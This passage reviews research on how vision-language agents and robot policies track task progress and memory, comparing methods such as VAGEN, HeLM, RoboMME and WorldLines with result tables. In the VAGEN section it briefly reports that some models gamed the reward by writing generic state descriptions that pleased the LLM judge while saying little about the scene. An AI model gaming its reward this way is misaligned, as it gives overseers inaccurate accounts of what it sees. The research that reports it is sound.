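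Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement lists three separate weaknesses: telling apart small visual details, keeping an accurate picture of task progress, and updating the plan in time. It doesn't report how many failures each one caused. One error can also lead to another. An agent that misses a stain and notes that the mug is clean may then follow its notes perfectly and put the dirty mug away.

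### Training a model to describe what it sees

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to write down the current state and predict the next one. The five simulated training tasks, scored from 0 to 1, were two grid puzzles, finding objects in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and reproducing a picture in code.

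| What the model writes before acting | House | Robot arm | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Current state and reasoning | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning and predicted next state | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Current state, reasoning and predicted next state | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| The same, with rewards for accuracy | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

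Describing only the current state did worse on average than free reasoning, but only because the model scored zero with the robot arm. That zero may mean that training failed in that case, rather than that describing the state is harmful. The version that wrote both states did best before the researchers added further rewards.

In the last row, the model also earned a reward at each turn for accurate descriptions,

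$$r_t = 0.5\, m(\hat{s}_t, s_t) + 0.5\, m(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the model's description, $s$ is the true state from the simulator, and $m$ measures how well they match. Wang and colleagues also changed the training so that each turn received credit for its own descriptions. Some models learned to exploit the reward with generic descriptions that satisfied the language model judging them but said little about the actual scene.

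In the puzzles, the model did better with plain language than with exact coordinates. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, it scored 0.61 with sentences and 0.28 with coordinates, probably because it couldn't read positions accurately from the image. With the robot arm, it did about equally well with either format. The prompt for that task already listed the object positions, so the high scores are weak evidence of the model's ability to see.

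### Robots that see only the present

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, usually a short burst at a time. Most VLAs see only the current images. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to press several buttons in order. After it presses the red button, the scene looks the same as before, so it presses that button again.

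The usual remedy is to give the policy a memory $M_t$ along with the current observation $o_t$ and the instruction $q$:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t, q) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \pi(a_t \mid o_t, q, M_t).$$

The memory can consist of past camera frames. Adding many frames takes a lot of computation, and Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving State Ambiguity in Robot Manipulation via Adaptive Working Memory Recoding*, warn that it can also cause overfitting, where a policy learns accidental patterns in its training examples. Many systems therefore compress the frames or retrieve only a few. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) instead keeps a sample of past frames as a timestamped video. With the same base model, this worked much better than compression or retrieval, which select what to keep before it is clear what the robot will need.

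The memory can also be text. In *MEM* (2026), one model keeps a written summary of past events and uses it to choose the next subtask. A second model controls the robot's movements based on that subtask and a few recent frames. The summary covers many minutes, and the frames show details that are hard to put into words.

A third approach is to estimate how far the robot has got. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a separate evaluator predicts progress within the current skill, using labels from human demonstrations. For example, a frame 30 seconds into a 40-second demonstration of wiping a window has a progress value of 0.75. These labels are easy to make, but they measure elapsed time rather than work done, so the progress value keeps rising even if the demonstrator pauses.

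*ProgressVLA* (2026) predicts a completion score from 0 to 1 and steers the robot towards movements that should raise it. This increased success and shortened runs in simulation, and it helped robots stop at the right time. But an estimator that uses only the current image gives identical views the same score. It may detect that the robot is halfway through pressing a button but be unable to distinguish the first press from the third.

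### Past frames compared with stage labels

*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to use something it can no longer see. Each version of the robot used the same base policy, $\pi_{0.5}$. One version received frames sampled evenly from everything the robot had seen so far. Another received a label for the next step, such as "pick up the green cube", with the cube's position in the image. A separate model wrote these labels, and it saw the current image and its own earlier labels. The researchers also tested a version that received the true labels from the simulator.

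| Task | No memory | Past frames | Predicted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cube $N$ times | 42.9 | 87.3 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Swing a cube back and forth $N$ times | 35.6 | 92.0 | 7.3 | 100.0 |
| Find a cube after a video shows where it was hidden | 20.4 | 32.7 | 88.7 | 98.8 |
| Repeat a pattern of movements from a video | 2.9 | 53.6 | 6.7 | 97.0 |
| Insert a peg as shown in a video | 1.6 | 7.6 | 3.3 | 15.6 |
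| Average of all 16 tasks | 17.9 | 44.5 | 32.7 | 84.1 |

In the swinging task, the robot succeeded every time with true labels but only 7% of the time with predicted ones. The robot could make the movements, but the labelling model didn't give it the right steps. Inserting the peg was hard even with true labels, mostly because it requires precise control.

The object's location mattered as much as the stage of the task. When the true labels left out the object's position, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 49.6%. A robot may know that its next step is to pick up the hidden green cube but not which cover to lift.

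Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a physical robot, with ten attempts at each of four tasks for each type of memory. The robot succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts without memory, 19 with predicted labels and 25 with past frames. It did better with labels when putting a given number of fruits in a container (9 successes against 6) and better with frames when drawing a pattern (8 against 2).

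*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) distinguishes tasks that depend on one past frame, such as the one showing a cover going over the cube, from tasks that depend on a running state, such as a count or the time that has passed. A single old frame won't show that the robot has swung the cube three times.

### A written memory on a physical robot

HeLM gives a robot arm a short written memory, such as "pressed twice". After every ten steps by the policy that moves the arm, a vision-language model checks whether an event from a predefined list has happened. If it has, the model updates the memory and gives the arm its next command.

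On five tasks with a physical arm, such as pressing a button a set number of times and searching drawers, HeLM fully succeeded in 81.3% of attempts. Full success meant completing every part in the right order and then stopping. The same system with saved images instead of text succeeded in 29.3% of attempts, and the basic VLA in none. The basic VLA completed 16.7% of the individual parts, but it repeatedly got the order wrong or failed to stop.

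HeLM's result seems to conflict with RoboMME, where frames did better than text overall, but the two studies used different tasks and stored and used images differently. HeLM's tasks mostly involve counts, orders and lists of finished steps, which are easy to write down, and someone had already specified which events mattered. RoboMME also includes movements that are difficult to describe in words.

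HeLM's written memory also needed a model trained to maintain it. In simulated tests on the LIBERO-Mem benchmark, the basic policy succeeded 36.5% of the time and HeLM 58.5%. Adding the high-level model without a memory lowered the basic policy's success rate to 12.0%, and adding it with a memory but without training it for these tasks lowered the rate to 8.5%. The untrained model often failed to notice that a task was complete or to write the correct memory.

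Kim and colleagues also sorted HeLM's failures on the physical arm by cause. Mistakes in detecting events accounted for 64.1%, failed movements for 31.2%, and actions done in the wrong order for only 4.7%. Most of the tracking failures began as errors of perception. In most detection failures, the model reported an event that hadn't happened, such as a drawer opening, and then wrote it into its memory, where HeLM had no way to correct it.

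*Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) shows a similar pattern in selected examples from a robot that stores its memory in a program. The memory was correct before the robot acted, but the arm missed its target or the robot misjudged whether it had finished a stage. Researchers can separate these causes because they can read the memory at every step, which is much harder when a neural network stores the history as numbers.

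### How much of the gain comes from tracking

Removing a tracker can make a robot fail for reasons that have little to do with knowing its progress. *ChainVLA* (2026) carries forward both a record of progress and the unfinished part of the robot's last movement. It solved 62.8% of tasks on RMBench, a simulated memory benchmark. It solved 3.0% without the progress record and 11.2% without the unfinished movement. Jerky movements may change what the camera sees and make progress harder to judge, so the two parts depend on each other.

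The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, also used stage tracking to tell apart moments that look alike (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*). It scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The runner-up, which relied mainly on more varied training and on practice with its own successful runs, scored 25.1%. It is therefore hard to tell from these scores how much the stage tracker helped.

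Finishing a stage doesn't guarantee that the robot is ready for the next one. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) cites tests in which completing one skill left the robot unable to start another. For instance, a robot might correctly record that it has put a mug down, but have left the mug where its arm can't reach.

### Keeping track of a home for several days

Most robot tests last minutes. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates households over several days, during which people talk, move things and change device settings. The benchmark has 21 planning tasks and 310 questions about what happened. In one case, Bob's coffee timer was normally set to 08:30 at weekends, but he set it to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot later changed it to 07:00. When someone asked about the mistake and the correction, an agent using Mem0 confused Bob's usual setting with the mistaken one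 and answered 08:30 and 07:00.

A memory system called ObsMem stores every value of the timer with its time and source, and records how far the robot can trust each fact. A fact is "fresh" if the robot observed it and nothing has happened since that could have changed it. It becomes "stale" or "uncertain" after events that might have changed it, and "contradicted" if new evidence conflicts with it. A robot that knows a flatmate has been in the kitchen could therefore mark the blue mug's location as stale without having seen anyone move the mug.

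ObsMem scored 0.71 out of 1 on the questions, while A-MEM, the best of the other memory systems, scored 0.58. A-MEM found a relevant part of the history almost as often as ObsMem, but it retrieved only 36% of the specific events needed, while ObsMem retrieved 54%. On the planning tasks, ObsMem scored 0.68 and A-MEM scored 0.54.

In a smaller test with 62 questions, hiding the state records lowered ObsMem's score from 0.70 to 0.60, and hiding the trust labels lowered it to 0.65. Removing the step that chooses which records to show the model lowered the score most, to 0.44, so performance depended on choosing records as well as keeping them accurate.

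WorldLines takes place in simulated homes, but the memory systems receive text rather than camera images. The text names each object and specifies which events the robot could see. A physical robot would have to work this out for itself, and could record an event that never happened as something it saw.

### From text games to cameras

Success in a text environment doesn't reliably predict success with images. Tupini and colleagues point out that agents that do well in ALFWorld do much worse on the corresponding tasks in 3D. Part of the reason is that a robot gets no written reply describing what its action did. It has to see whether the mug is in the cabinet, on the cabinet's edge or still in its hand.

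Some findings from text have parallels in these experiments. Notes helped some AsgardBench agents and hurt others, as state lines did in StateAct. But none of these studies ran the same tracker on the same tasks with text and then with images, so they can't show how much of a tracker's benefit remains when the agent works from images. Researchers could test this with ALFWorld and ALFRED, which contain matching tasks. To measure how much of the loss comes from perception, they could give the tracker the true list of objects and events in one version and make it read them from images in another.
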